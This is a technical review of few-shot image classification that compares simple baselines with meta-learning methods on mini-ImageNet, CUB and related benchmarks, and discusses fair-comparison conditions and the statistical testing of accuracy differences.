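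Luo and colleagues compared logistic regression and nearest centroid on scaled features from eleven backbones, each trained on mini-ImageNet in a different way. At 1-shot, nearest centroid was ahead on eight backbones, by at most 0.61 points. At 5-shot, logistic regression was ahead on all eleven, by 0.04 to 2.11 points. Every lead of more than one point was on a backbone trained by meta-learning. On a ResNet-12 with ordinary training, logistic regression scored 80.01% and nearest centroid 79.97%. At 5-shot, logistic regression is therefore clearly better than classifying by the single nearest image but hardly better than classifying by the nearest class average.

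### Self-distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the two have the same architecture. Tian and colleagues first trained a backbone in the ordinary way. They then trained an identical network from scratch on the same images with the loss

α × (cross-entropy with the true labels) + β × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities).

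The student can become the teacher of a third network, and so on. Accuracy rose for the first two or three generations and then began to fall, though it fell less with unit-length features. The mini-ImageNet result comes from the second generation of students, which was chosen using the validation classes, so it took three full training runs instead of one.

The teacher's probabilities carry information that the labels lack. Under an ordinary label, every class except goat is equally wrong for a picture of a white goat, whereas a trained network gives some probability to horse and almost none to aeroplane. Tian and colleagues suggested that a student trained to match these probabilities learns how similar the classes are, which should help it classify new ones.

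The benefit of self-distillation varies. On mini-ImageNet, it added 2.8 points at 1-shot and 2.5 at 5-shot with the ResNet-12, but only 0.6 at 1-shot with a four-layer network. When Li and colleagues reproduced the ResNet-12 baseline without distillation, they got 62.80% at 1-shot and 79.57% at 5-shot, close to the original results. Distillation raised these to 63.44% and 80.17%, a gain of about 0.6 points in each setting.

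### The claim and the scores

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the simple baseline outperforms the state of the art, and self-distillation improves it further. The most informative comparison is with MetaOptNet, the method of *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*. MetaOptNet also fits a regularised linear classifier (a support vector machine) to each support set, but it trains the backbone on episodes so that this classifier does well. All scores below are for a ResNet-12, with 1-shot listed before 5-shot.

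| Benchmark | MetaOptNet | Baseline | Baseline with self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 62.64 / 78.63 | 62.02 / 79.64 | 64.82 / 82.14 |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.6 / 84.3 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 73.9 / 86.9 |
| FC100 | 41.1 / 55.5 | 42.6 / 59.1 | 44.6 / 60.9 |

Without distillation, the baseline was slightly behind at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS and ahead in the other four comparisons. On tieredImageNet, it led all earlier methods by at least three points. The 0.62-point deficit on mini-ImageNet is about the size of the baseline's confidence interval, so the body of the paper, which uses the word "comparable", describes that result better than the abstract does. Tian and colleagues also reported strong scores on Meta-Dataset.

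The distilled baseline has the highest accuracy throughout the table, but it is less simple. It reaches 64.82% on mini-ImageNet without episodic training, so episodic training is unnecessary for that accuracy. MetaOptNet was not distilled, however, so the comparison does not show that whole-classification training gives better features than MetaOptNet's. The original comparison included one distilled rival, a single network that Dvornik and colleagues distilled from an ensemble of 20. It scored 59.48% and 75.62%, but they did not use episodic training either.

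Meta-learning methods benefit from self-distillation too. Li and colleagues applied it to three of them, and each improved at both 1-shot and 5-shot. R2D2, the one most like MetaOptNet, fits a ridge regression in every episode. It gained 2.06 points at 1-shot and 1.94 at 5-shot. If MetaOptNet gained as much, it would score about 64.7% and 80.6% on mini-ImageNet. The distilled baseline's 1-shot lead would nearly disappear, and its 5-shot lead would fall from 3.5 points to about 1.6. A fair comparison requires distilling both methods or neither, and distilling neither takes much less compute.

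Results with small networks need more caution. Tian and colleagues reported 55.25% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet with a four-layer backbone and concluded that meta-learning is no better than a good set of features in small networks either. Using logistic regression on a four-layer network with ordinary training, Luo and colleagues got 51.07% and Li and colleagues got 47.97%. Both groups used their own training settings, so these were not exact replications. Tian and colleagues also took their features from the final layer of class scores, but that added at most one point. The seven-point spread between versions of the same baseline is larger than many of the gains claimed for new methods.

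### Merging the tasks and doing without labels

Whole-classification training might work well because it uses the data of every task, or because it makes the network separate all the classes at once. Tian and colleagues tested this by training a shared backbone with a separate classification layer for each task. The backbone learned from all the tasks, but each layer had to separate only the classes in its own task. This version scored 58.53% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet, compared with 62.02% for whole-classification training. The gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from separating classes that would never appear together in the same small task.

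Merging works only if the labels mean the same thing in every task. *The Role of Global Labels in Few-Shot Classification* (2021) points out that this condition fails when people label each task independently, for example by numbering its classes from one to five. Class 3 may be a dog in one task and a cup in another, and dogs may appear under several numbers. Episodic training needs only labels that are consistent within a task. The standard benchmarks come with shared class names that the baseline can use, but an application may not have them.

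Tian and colleagues also trained backbones without labels, using two self-supervised methods, MoCo and CMC. Both train a network to produce similar features for different views of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. With logistic regression on top, the ResNet-50 results on mini-ImageNet were as follows.

| Training of the backbone | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| with labels | 57.56 | 73.81 |
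| MoCo | 54.19 | 73.04 |
| CMC | 56.10 | 73.87 |

At 5-shot, ResNet-50 features trained without labels were about as good as those trained with them. But the ResNet-50 trained with labels was weak for this baseline, since the much smaller ResNet-12 reached 62.02% at 1-shot and 79.64% at 5-shot. According to the abstract, the baseline outperforms the state of the art with either supervised or self-supervised features, yet the best self-supervised 1-shot score is 6.5 points below MetaOptNet's. The results therefore don't show that a baseline without labels could match the leading methods.

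### Choosing between the two classifiers

In theory, centroids work better when examples are few and logistic regression when they are plentiful. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) restates a classic result of Ng and Jordan for naive Bayes, a classifier that models how the features of each class are distributed. Naive Bayes needs fewer examples to approach its lowest possible error, but logistic regression has the lower error once there are enough examples. For frozen features from pre-trained networks, *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) finds that naive Bayes requires a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression requires a number that grows in proportion to it. The nearest-centroid rule is naive Bayes with the added assumption that features vary equally in all classes and directions,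 so the result should apply to centroids at least roughly.

Experiments with larger support sets fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues found that logistic regression's error fell steadily as they added examples per class, while nearest centroid improved more slowly. Adding classes had the opposite effect, quickly lowering logistic regression's accuracy. Li and colleagues measured the same reversal on mini-ImageNet with unit-length features.

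| Task | 1-NN (apparently class averages) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 60.64 | 61.61 |
| 5-way 5-shot | 78.85 | 78.80 |
| 10-way 5-shot | 66.20 | 65.18 |
| 20-way 1-shot | 31.70 | 32.47 |
| 20-way 5-shot | 53.15 | 51.25 |

For one to five examples per class, nearest centroid is the better default. It has no penalty strength to tune, and it is at least as good as logistic regression when there are many classes with five examples each. Logistic regression becomes the stronger baseline as the number of examples per class grows. It may also be better under domain shift, where the new classes can depend on different features from the base classes. In a 5-shot test on birds after training on mini-ImageNet, a single frozen network with a fitted linear classifier scored 65.57% in one study, and a later ensemble of 20 centroid classifiers by Dvornik and colleagues scored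 65.04%.

Both classifiers take about a second per episode on stored features, so a researcher can easily report both. For logistic regression, the researcher should scale the features to unit length and choose λ on episodes drawn from the validation classes, with the same number of classes and examples as the test episodes. A researcher who reports only one classifier should also choose it on validation episodes, because picking the one that scores higher on the test episodes would give the baseline a small unfair advantage.

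## Giving every method the same network, training and information

In 2019, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to compare few-shot methods on equal terms. They re-implemented four meta-learning methods and two simple baselines in one code base, with the same networks, optimiser and data augmentation. The better baseline roughly tied with the best meta-learning method on mini-ImageNet. A later group raised the 1-shot accuracy of a baseline from the same code by more than eight points, largely by training it differently, so even with this careful comparison, Chen and colleagues had underestimated what a simple method could do.

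### Baseline and Baseline++

Chen and colleagues call the simpler of the two methods Baseline. It starts with whole-classification training. In each test episode, it keeps the backbone frozen and trains a new linear layer on the support set for 100 steps, with four images per step. This is close to the logistic-regression baseline of Tian and colleagues, but it does not scale the features to unit length.

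Baseline++ replaces the linear layer with a cosine classifier, both in training and in the test episodes. For an image with feature vector f(x), the score of class j is the cosine of the angle between f(x) and the class's weight vector wⱼ:

sⱼ = f(x)·wⱼ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖wⱼ‖).

The method multiplies each score by a learned factor and converts the results to probabilities with a softmax. The factor is necessary because each score is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. With 64 base classes and no factor, the correct class could get a probability of at most e/(e + 63e⁻¹), or about 10%.

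A cosine classifier ignores the length of the feature vector, so the network can raise the correct class's score only by turning the vector towards that class's weight vector. Training therefore draws the feature vectors of each class towards a common direction, which reduces the variation within the class. The weight vectors come to act as prototypes, although the network never trains on episodes. SimpleShot also compares angles, but only at test time, after ordinary training with a linear layer. Chen and colleagues, who did not claim the cosine classifier as their own idea, wanted to know how well it could perform without meta-learning.

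The four meta-learning methods were Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, MAML and Relation Networks. Relation Networks trains a small network to score how well a query matches a class, instead of using a fixed distance between them.

### The effect of data augmentation

Chen and colleagues trained the plain Baseline with and without data augmentation. The scores are for 5-way tasks on mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network.

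| Version of the baseline | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| score from earlier literature | 41.08 | 51.04 |
| re-implemented without augmentation | 36.35 | 54.50 |
| re-implemented with augmentation | 42.11 | 62.53 |

Training the baseline with augmentation raised its 5-shot accuracy by 8.0 points. The best meta-learning method in the main comparison scored 66.60%, which was 4.1 points above the baseline. Without augmentation in the baseline's training, that lead would have been 12.1 points, and two thirds of it would have come from training the baseline poorly.

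The gain over the earlier literature looks larger still, at 11.5 points, but that figure may mix two classifiers. Chen and colleagues took the old scores from Ravi and Larochelle, and Finn and colleagues had labelled one of them, the 41.08%, as nearest neighbour. An experiment in the appendix of the 2019 study supports that label. On the same features, nearest neighbour scored higher than the trained layer at 1-shot (44.18% against 42.11%) and lower at 5-shot (56.68% against 62.53%). The old scores are also higher than the re-implemented ones without augmentation at 1-shot and lower at 5-shot. Comparing 54.50% with 62.53% is therefore the safer way to measure what augmentation does.

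Poor re-implementations of the meta-learning methods would have favored the baselines, so Chen and colleagues checked their versions against the published scores. None fell more than two points short when trained with the original episode sizes. Their version of Matching Networks scored 63.48% at 5-shot, up from the published 55.31%, which they credited to rescaling the inputs to its softmax.

### Results with a four-layer network

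All the methods below use augmentation and the same four-layer backbone, and the 95% confidence intervals are between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

| Method | mini-ImageNet 1-shot | mini-ImageNet 5-shot | CUB 1-shot | CUB 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.11 | 62.53 | 47.12 | 64.16 |
| Baseline++ | 48.24 | 66.43 | 60.53 | 79.34 |
| Matching Networks | 48.14 | 63.48 | 60.52 | 75.29 |
| Prototypical Networks | 44.42 | 64.24 | 50.46 | 76.39 |
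| MAML | 46.47 | 62.71 | 54.73 | 75.75 |
| Relation Networks | 49.31 | 66.60 | 62.34 | 77.84 |

Baseline++ came within 0.2 points of Relation Networks at 5-shot on mini-ImageNet and beat every meta-learning method at 5-shot on CUB. The plain Baseline scored lowest in every column. The cosine classifier alone raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on mini-ImageNet and 13 to 15 on CUB, so with this small network, the choice of final layer mattered more than whether training was episodic or whole-classification.

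Identical settings did not suit every method equally. Chen and colleagues trained all the meta-learning methods on 5-way episodes, whereas Snell and colleagues had trained Prototypical Networks on 30-way episodes for 1-shot tests and 20-way episodes for 5-shot tests. With those larger episodes, the re-implemented Prototypical Networks' scores on mini-ImageNet rose from 44.42% to 47.74% in the 1-shot test and from 64.24% to 66.68% in the 5-shot test. The new 5-shot score is slightly higher than any 5-shot score in the table. A fair comparison should give each method the same opportunity for tuning, even if the resulting settings differ.

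The amount of training also differed. The baselines passed through the 38,400 base images 400 times, for a total of about 15 million images. The meta-learning methods trained on 60,000 episodes for 1-shot tests and 40,000 for 5-shot tests, or 4 to 5 million images. Chen and colleagues used the validation classes to pick the best stopping point for the meta-learning methods, but describe no such choice for the baselines on this benchmark. Longer training helps only until a network overfits, so it is hard to tell from these numbers which side had the advantage.

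### Results with deeper networks

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a six-layer network and three ResNets. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six methods, calculated from their results.

| Test | 4 layers | 6 layers | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB 1-shot | 15.2 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| CUB 5-shot | 15.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
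| mini-ImageNet 1-shot | 7.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| mini-ImageNet 5-shot | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

On CUB, the methods converged as the network deepened. Chen and colleagues attributed this to variation within classes, which they measured and found to be smaller in deeper networks. The cosine classifier in Baseline++ was meant to reduce the same variation, so it had less to add in a deep network. Baseline++ led the plain Baseline by more than 13 points with four layers, but by only 0.04 points at 1-shot and 0.23 at 5-shot with ResNet-34. Meta-learning kept a moderate lead with ResNet-34. Matching Networks reached 73.49% at 1-shot and Prototypical Networks 87.86% at 5-shot, compared with 68.00% and 84.50% for Baseline++.

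Results on mini-ImageNet were less regular. The 1-shot scores moved closer together up to ResNet-10 and then spread slightly. The 5-shot scores moved apart because some meta-learning methods gained little from a larger network. MAML and the plain Baseline tied with the four-layer network, but moving to ResNet-34 improved MAML by 3.2 points and the Baseline by 10.9, which put the Baseline 7.6 points ahead. How MAML compares with the Baseline therefore depends on which network is tested.

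Chen and colleagues suspected that the base and novel classes are less alike in mini-ImageNet than in CUB, and they pursued this idea by training networks on mini-ImageNet and testing them on birds. Weak tuning is another possible reason, since Laenen and Bertinetto later got a much higher 1-shot score from Prototypical Networks with a ResNet-12. The comparison also does not isolate depth, because the four-layer network received images of 84 by 84 pixels and the ResNets received images of 224 by 224.

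### An undertrained baseline

In an appendix to *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues started from the 2019 code and changed one item at a time until they reached their own baseline, a nearest-centroid classifier with cosine similarity. They report scores for 5-way 1-shot tasks on mini-ImageNet, with confidence intervals of 0.7 to 0.8 points.

| Change | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 code, re-run | 50.84 | |
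| nearest centroid instead of a trained layer | 52.15 | +1.31 |
| 50 passes through the data instead of 300 | 53.37 | +1.22 |
| no random colour changes | 56.06 | +2.69 |
| 84-pixel images enlarged to 224 pixels | 50.49 | −5.57 |
| ResNet-12 instead of ResNet-18 | 53.59 | +3.10 |
| SGD instead of Adam, with new learning rate and batch size | 59.19 | +5.60 |

(Chen, Liu and colleagues call the starting point Baseline++, but the published score they quote for it, 51.75%, is that of the plain Baseline with ResNet-18. Baseline++ scored 51.87%.)

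The last step, switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gives the largest improvement. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas SGD uses one learning rate for all of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and the batch size from 16 to 128, so the 5.6-point gain reflects all three changes together. SGD with a high initial learning rate is a standard recipe for training on ImageNet, so researchers could have used it in 2019 without developing a new method.

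Augmentation as a whole had raised accuracy a great deal in 2019, but removing random colour changes also helped, so some kinds of augmentation may harm a particular network. Starting from smaller originals lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, which shows how much the ResNets in the 2019 study had gained from full-size photographs. Most other papers used the 84-pixel images, so their scores are not comparable with those of a network trained on more detailed images.

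The size of each step depends on the order in which Chen, Liu and colleagues made the changes. The colour step, for example, might have added more or less accuracy if it had come after the switch to SGD. But later results confirm that the baselines had room to improve. In *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with nearly the same recipe as SimpleShot and tested several classifiers on it. Although they used 84-pixel images, both baselines scored higher than in the 2019 study. The plain Baseline rose from 51.75% to 56.0% at 1-shot and from 74.27% to 78.9% at 5-shot. Baseline++ rose from 51.87% to 60.4% at 1-shot and from 75.68% to 79.7% at 5-shot.

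Training the baseline better strengthens the 2019 finding that whole-classification training is enough to reach the scores in that comparison. It does not settle how the methods rank, because the meta-learning methods in the 2019 study had also used Adam and might have improved with better training too. Veilleux and colleagues did not test this. For episodic methods, they downloaded networks that others had trained, and Prototypical Networks scored 53.4% at 1-shot, 9.6 points below SimpleShot. When Laenen and Bertinetto trained both methods carefully, the gap was less than one point.

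### Transductive fine-tuning

Methods with the same network and training can still differ in the information they use at test time. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) proposed a baseline that uses the unlabelled queries of an episode to adjust the network before classifying them. This makes it transductive, whereas inductive methods classify each query on its own.

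The procedure begins with whole-classification training. For each episode, Dhillon and colleagues add a new linear layer whose initial weights are the scaled average outputs for each class's support images. Before any further training, this layer acts much like a nearest-centroid classifier with cosine similarity. They then fine-tune all the weights, including the backbone, to minimise

(1/|S|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈S −log p(y | x) + (1/|Q|) Σₓ∈Q H(p(· | x)),

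where S is the support set, Q is the query set and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of a prediction. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images. The second is small when the network is confident about the queries, whether or not it is right, so it needs no labels.

With five classes, entropy is highest, at log 5 ≈ 1.61, when every class has a probability of 20%. It falls to 1.23 when one class has 60% and the other four have 10% each, and to 0.22 when one has 96% and the others have 1% each. Lowering the entropy pushes each query towards the class it already resembles most, and because all images share the same weights, similar queries tend to move together. In one episode that Dhillon and colleagues plotted, the queries gathered around their support images and accuracy rose from 64% to 73.3%.

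Most of the benefit depends on changing the backbone. When Dhillon and colleagues froze it, the same loss gave 58.38% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet, no better than the initial classifier's 58.47%. With all the weights free to change, it gave 68.11%. These three scores come from networks trained on the validation classes too. Updating all the weights is slower, taking 20.8 seconds per episode compared with 0.07 seconds for Prototypical Networks on the same backbone.

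With a wide ResNet trained on only the 64 base classes, transductive fine-tuning reached 65.73% at 1-shot on mini-ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning, which drops the entropy term on the queries, reached 57.73%. Across the four standard benchmarks, transductive fine-tuning gained between 4.9 and 8.0 points at 1-shot. At 5-shot, using the queries made almost no difference, with the two versions within 0.4 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

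The gain also depends on the network. These are 1-shot scores on mini-ImageNet, along with the best competing method that Dhillon and colleagues list for a similar network.

| Backbone | Initial classifier | Ordinary fine-tuning | Transductive fine-tuning | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-layer network | 50.69 | 49.43 | 50.46 | 55.51 (Transductive Propagation) |
| ResNet-12 | 54.21 | 56.67 | 62.35 | 62.64 (MetaOptNet, wider network) |
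| wide ResNet | 56.17 | 57.73 | 65.73 | none with the same training classes |

Transductive Propagation spreads labels from the support images to the queries along a graph of similarities, so it uses the queries too. It beat the baseline by five points with the small network. With ResNet-12, the baseline tied with MetaOptNet at 1-shot but scored 74.53% to MetaOptNet's 78.63% at 5-shot, although MetaOptNet had a somewhat wider network. The abstract describes the baseline as better than the state of the art on four benchmarks, but on mini-ImageNet that was true only at 1-shot with the wide ResNet.

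### Comparing methods with unequal information

Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) warned in *TaskNorm* that transductive methods' extra information can make comparisons unfair. If a transductive baseline beats an inductive meta-learning method, the cause may be its access to the queries rather than the training of its backbone, and the meta-learning method might have gained as much from the same access.

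Results from Dhillon and colleagues isolate the effect of using the queries. They compare fine-tuning with LEO, a meta-learning method that, like MAML, adapts to each support set by optimisation. LEO's published scores come from the same type of wide ResNet, also trained on the training and validation classes together. At 1-shot on mini-ImageNet, LEO scored 61.76%, ordinary fine-tuning 59.62%, and transductive fine-tuning, which also uses the queries, 68.11%. The baseline therefore needed the queries to beat LEO at 1-shot. At 5-shot, ordinary fine-tuning beat LEO without them, by 79.93% to 77.59%, which is much stronger evidence against the need for meta-learning than the transductive result at 1-shot.

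A transductive baseline's score is not comparable with that of a method restricted to one query at a time, even though neither uses additional data. Veilleux and colleagues point out that both kinds of method receive the same support and query images and differ only in whether they classify the queries jointly. Dhillon and colleagues add that their transductive method does not need a large batch, since it still scored 66.94% at 1-shot with one query per class. These are good reasons to use the method where queries arrive in groups, but classifying one query at a time may be the only option when photographs arrive singly or when privacy rules forbid pooling them.

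Some meta-learning methods also had this advantage, usually without being labelled as transductive. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a batch from the network's activations and divides by their standard deviation. An ordinary network uses stored averages at test time, but MAML uses the statistics of the test batch, which contains all the queries. Bronskill and colleagues found that MAML did no better than chance with stored averages. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) reports that sharing information between queries through batch normalisation raised accuracy in every case tested, and lists first-order MAML's 48.07% as a transductive score. SimpleShot classifies each query alone, so its tie with MAML is stronger evidence for the simple baseline than a tie on equal information would be.

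The standard benchmarks give transductive methods further information, since every class in an episode has the same number of queries. Veilleux and colleagues instead drew the class proportions at random, keeping 75 queries in total, so the number per class still averaged 15 but had a standard deviation of about 9. With the same ResNet-18 on mini-ImageNet, the accuracy of transductive fine-tuning fell from 63.6% to 58.5% at 1-shot and from 82.1% to 74.8% at 5-shot. SimpleShot stayed at about 63.0% and 80.1%, because it classifies each query independently.

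Dhillon and colleagues had pointed out that their loss does not require balanced queries. The formula does work for any mixture of classes, but the method's accuracy evidently depends on the balance. Even on balanced episodes, the method beat SimpleShot by only 0.6 points at 1-shot and 2.0 at 5-shot once both had the same training recipe. The queries are still useful. In the unbalanced test, the best transductive method was one that Veilleux and colleagues had designed for such cases, and it scored 67.4% at 1-shot and 82.5% at 5-shot.

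### Validation classes and separate tuning

Some researchers train the final network on the validation classes as well as the base classes, which raises the number of training classes from 64 to 80 for mini-ImageNet and from 60 to 80 for FC100. Dhillon and colleagues reported results with and without the validation classes. On FC100, adding them raised the accuracy of transductive fine-tuning from 43.16% to 50.44% at 1-shot and from 57.57% to 65.74% at 5-shot, and MetaOptNet gained six or seven points. On mini-ImageNet, the gains were about two points for transductive fine-tuning and one and a half for MetaOptNet. On tieredImageNet, which already has 351 training classes, the gains were negligible.

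Comparing scores from different training sets can easily inflate a method's lead. On 1-shot FC100, transductive fine-tuning beat MetaOptNet by 2.1 points when both used the smaller training set and by 3.2 when both used the larger one. Comparing the baseline's larger-set score with MetaOptNet's smaller-set score would give a lead of 9.3 points. A researcher who merges the validation classes into the training set also has none left for validation, and has to fix the settings beforehand.

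Tuning a method separately for each protocol (the number of classes and examples in an episode) is harder to detect in a table of results. Dhillon and colleagues noted that LEO's settings differed between protocols by up to six orders of magnitude, and that TADAM used different numbers of queries. They estimated that tuning the weight of their entropy term for each benchmark and protocol would have raised their own scores by one or two points, but they left it at 1. They chose the other fine-tuning settings once, on 1-shot validation episodes of mini-ImageNet.

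One practical argument against training a model for a set number of classes or examples is that a user may not know these numbers in advance and cannot prepare a model for every possibility. The 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues illustrates the drawback of training for one case. They trained methods on 5-way episodes and tested them on 20-way ones, with five examples per class and a ResNet-18. The lead of Baseline++ over Prototypical Networks grew from 2.0 to 5.9 points. Training on 20-way episodes might have reduced the gap, but it would have required holding about 400 images in memory at each step.

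A single set of settings may also not suit every task. In tests with up to 160 classes, Dhillon and colleagues found that the entropy term outweighed the cross-entropy, so they divided the entropy term by the logarithm of the number of classes. A rule like this is still fair if the researcher fixes it before testing and applies it to every task. Separate tuning is also fair if the research question is how well a method can do on one known type of task, provided that the baseline is tuned as much as the method.

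### A checklist for fair comparisons

Most of these conditions require the researcher to re-run the rival method. Dhillon and colleagues preferred published scores, because re-implementing a method without the original code is impractical and often gives lower results. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by first reproducing the published score with the original network and settings, and only then moving the method to the shared network. If the reproduced score is lower than the published one, the researcher should report both.

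| What to hold equal | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|
| backbone, including its width | The winner's lead shrinks or disappears when both methods use the same network. |
| image size and dataset version | One method's accuracy drops when it receives the benchmark's standard images. |
| augmentation, optimiser and length of training | Two runs of the same method with different recipes differ by more than the claimed gain. |
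| extra stages, such as self-distillation | The losing method improves by a similar amount when it gets the same stage. |
| training classes | One score is marked "train + val", or no classes remain for validation. |
| access to the queries | A method's accuracy changes when it receives the queries one at a time. |
| knowledge of class proportions | A method's accuracy falls when the classes have unequal numbers of queries. |
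| effort spent on tuning | One method has separate settings for 1-shot and 5-shot tasks, and the other has a single default. |
| choice of stopping point | One score comes from the best validation result, and the other from the end of training. |
| quality of the re-implementation | The rival scores well below its published result under its original settings. |
| origin of the scores | The table combines new runs of one method with copied scores of another. |

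## Deciding whether a difference is real

Even in a fair comparison, the gap between two scores may be due to chance, because each score is an average over randomly drawn episodes. With typical few-shot results, 600 episodes are enough to detect a one-point gain if both methods classify the same episodes, but not if each method is tested on different episodes. The usual margin of error covers only the random choice of episodes, but chance in training the network and in choosing the novel classes can matter just as much.

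### What the margin of error means

Dhillon and colleagues report a 1-shot accuracy of 65.73% ± 0.68 for transductive fine-tuning on mini-ImageNet. The first number is the average over 1,000 episodes, and the second is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times, each with 1,000 new episodes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average over all possible episodes.

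The half-width measures the uncertainty of the average. It is much smaller than the spread between episodes, which is the standard deviation s of the individual accuracies. For n independent episodes,

half-width = 1.96 s/√n,

so here s = 0.68 × √1000 / 1.96 ≈ 11 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of episodes score between 44% and 87%.

Running more episodes shrinks the half-width of the confidence interval but not the spread of accuracy across episodes. The SimpleShot scores have intervals of about ±0.2 from 10,000 episodes, which implies a spread of about 10 points. Their intervals are narrower because they use ten times as many episodes, not because the method is steadier.

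Some of the spread in accuracy between episodes comes from the small number of queries. If each of 75 queries independently had a 66% chance of being right, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points even if all episodes were equally difficult. The rest comes from the classes and images drawn. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) measured the effects of classes and images separately on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, using logistic regression on a wide ResNet. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98% over 10,000 episodes. In a smaller sample, the standard deviation was 5.85 points. It averaged 2.02 points with the classes fixed and the labelled images redrawn, and 4.37 points with each class's labelled images fixed and the classes redrawn. The choice of classes matters more because some, such as the various mammals, are easy to confuse.

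### The argument from a wide spread

Dhillon and colleagues estimated the spread for several published methods and plotted it beside the averages. They thought the spreads were so large that progress "may be illusory", especially since none of the methods beat their baseline. They recommended reporting the standard deviation as well as the confidence interval.

A difference in average accuracy can be real even when each method's accuracy has a wide spread across episodes. Suppose method B classifies exactly one more of the 75 queries correctly than method A in every episode. Both methods could have a spread of 11 points, and their accuracies would overlap almost completely on a plot, even though B is 1.3 points more accurate in every episode.

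Some differences in the plot were not small compared with the spread. MetaOptNet's 62.64% is 13 points above Prototypical Networks' 49.42%, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The stronger reason to doubt that gain is that the two methods used different backbones.

The spread of results across tasks matters to someone with a single task to solve, because the average is a poor guide to how well a method will do on it. Shimabucoro and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that current benchmarks and validation methods do not reliably measure performance on individual tasks.

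### Testing on the same episodes

Suppose a researcher tests two methods on 600 episodes each, and each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points across episodes. The 95% confidence interval for each average then has a half-width of 1.96 × 11/√600 ≈ 0.88 points. The half-width for the difference between the averages depends on whether the researcher tested both methods on the same episodes.

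Let ρ be the correlation between the two methods' accuracies across episodes. The difference in accuracy on one episode then has variance s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ), so

half-width of the difference = 1.96 s √(2(1 − ρ)/n).

If the methods are tested on different episodes, the correlation ρ between their scores is zero. If they share episodes, ρ is usually positive, because an episode that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting one method's score from the other's on each episode cancels this shared difficulty.

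| Design | Half-width of the difference | Interval for an observed gain of 1 point | Chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| different episodes | 1.24 | −0.24 to 2.24 | 35% |
| same episodes, ρ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 to 1.88 | 61% |
| same episodes, ρ = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 1.56 | 94% |

When the two methods are tested on different episodes, the interval includes zero, so the researcher cannot tell a one-point gain from no gain. The gain is clear if both are tested on the same episodes and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Matching that precision with separate episodes would take five times as many, or 3,000 per method.

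A paired comparison is easy to run. The researcher fixes the random seed that draws the episodes, saves each method's accuracy on every episode, and subtracts one list from the other. The mean of these differences is the estimated gain, and their standard deviation replaces s in the original formula. A researcher who has only a rival method's published average cannot pair the results, because pairing requires both methods' accuracies on each episode.

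A correlation of 0.8 is somewhat higher than the published figures, which mostly come from comparing different networks or training methods. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.675 for two combinations of backbone and classifier on images of traffic signs. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021) measures an episode's difficulty by a model's average error on it (the negative log-likelihood). The rank correlation of difficulty was above 0.65 for every pair of training algorithms tested, and ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 between a four-layer network and a ResNet-12. In the example above, the interval around an observed one-point gain would exclude zero at any correlation over about 0.36.

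Many readers instead check whether the two methods' separate intervals overlap. This is stricter than either calculation, since two intervals of ±0.88 overlap unless the averages differ by more than 1.76 points. Lafargue and colleagues compared this overlap rule with paired tests on 135 pairs of methods. They found a clear winner in 57 cases with the overlap rule and in 94 with the paired tests. Some of the increase probably comes from dropping the overlap rule, and the rest from pairing.

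### Small but detectable differences

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of results. Here a one-point gain gives d = 1/11 ≈ 0.09. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so this gain is well below "small" even though the paired test detects it.

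Statistical significance depends on the number of episodes, which a researcher can increase almost at will. With 10,000 shared episodes and a correlation of 0.8, the half-width falls to 0.14 points, so a gain of 0.2 points would be significant with a d of only 0.02. With eight episodes, even a gain of several points might not be significant.

Whether a gain matters depends on how the method will be used. If one method is a percentage point more accurate on average, and the two methods' accuracies across episodes have a correlation of 0.8, the better method would score higher on only about 56% of episodes, ignoring ties. Someone with one task might reasonably choose the method that needs less compute. For a service that classifies a million images, the same gain would prevent about 10,000 errors.

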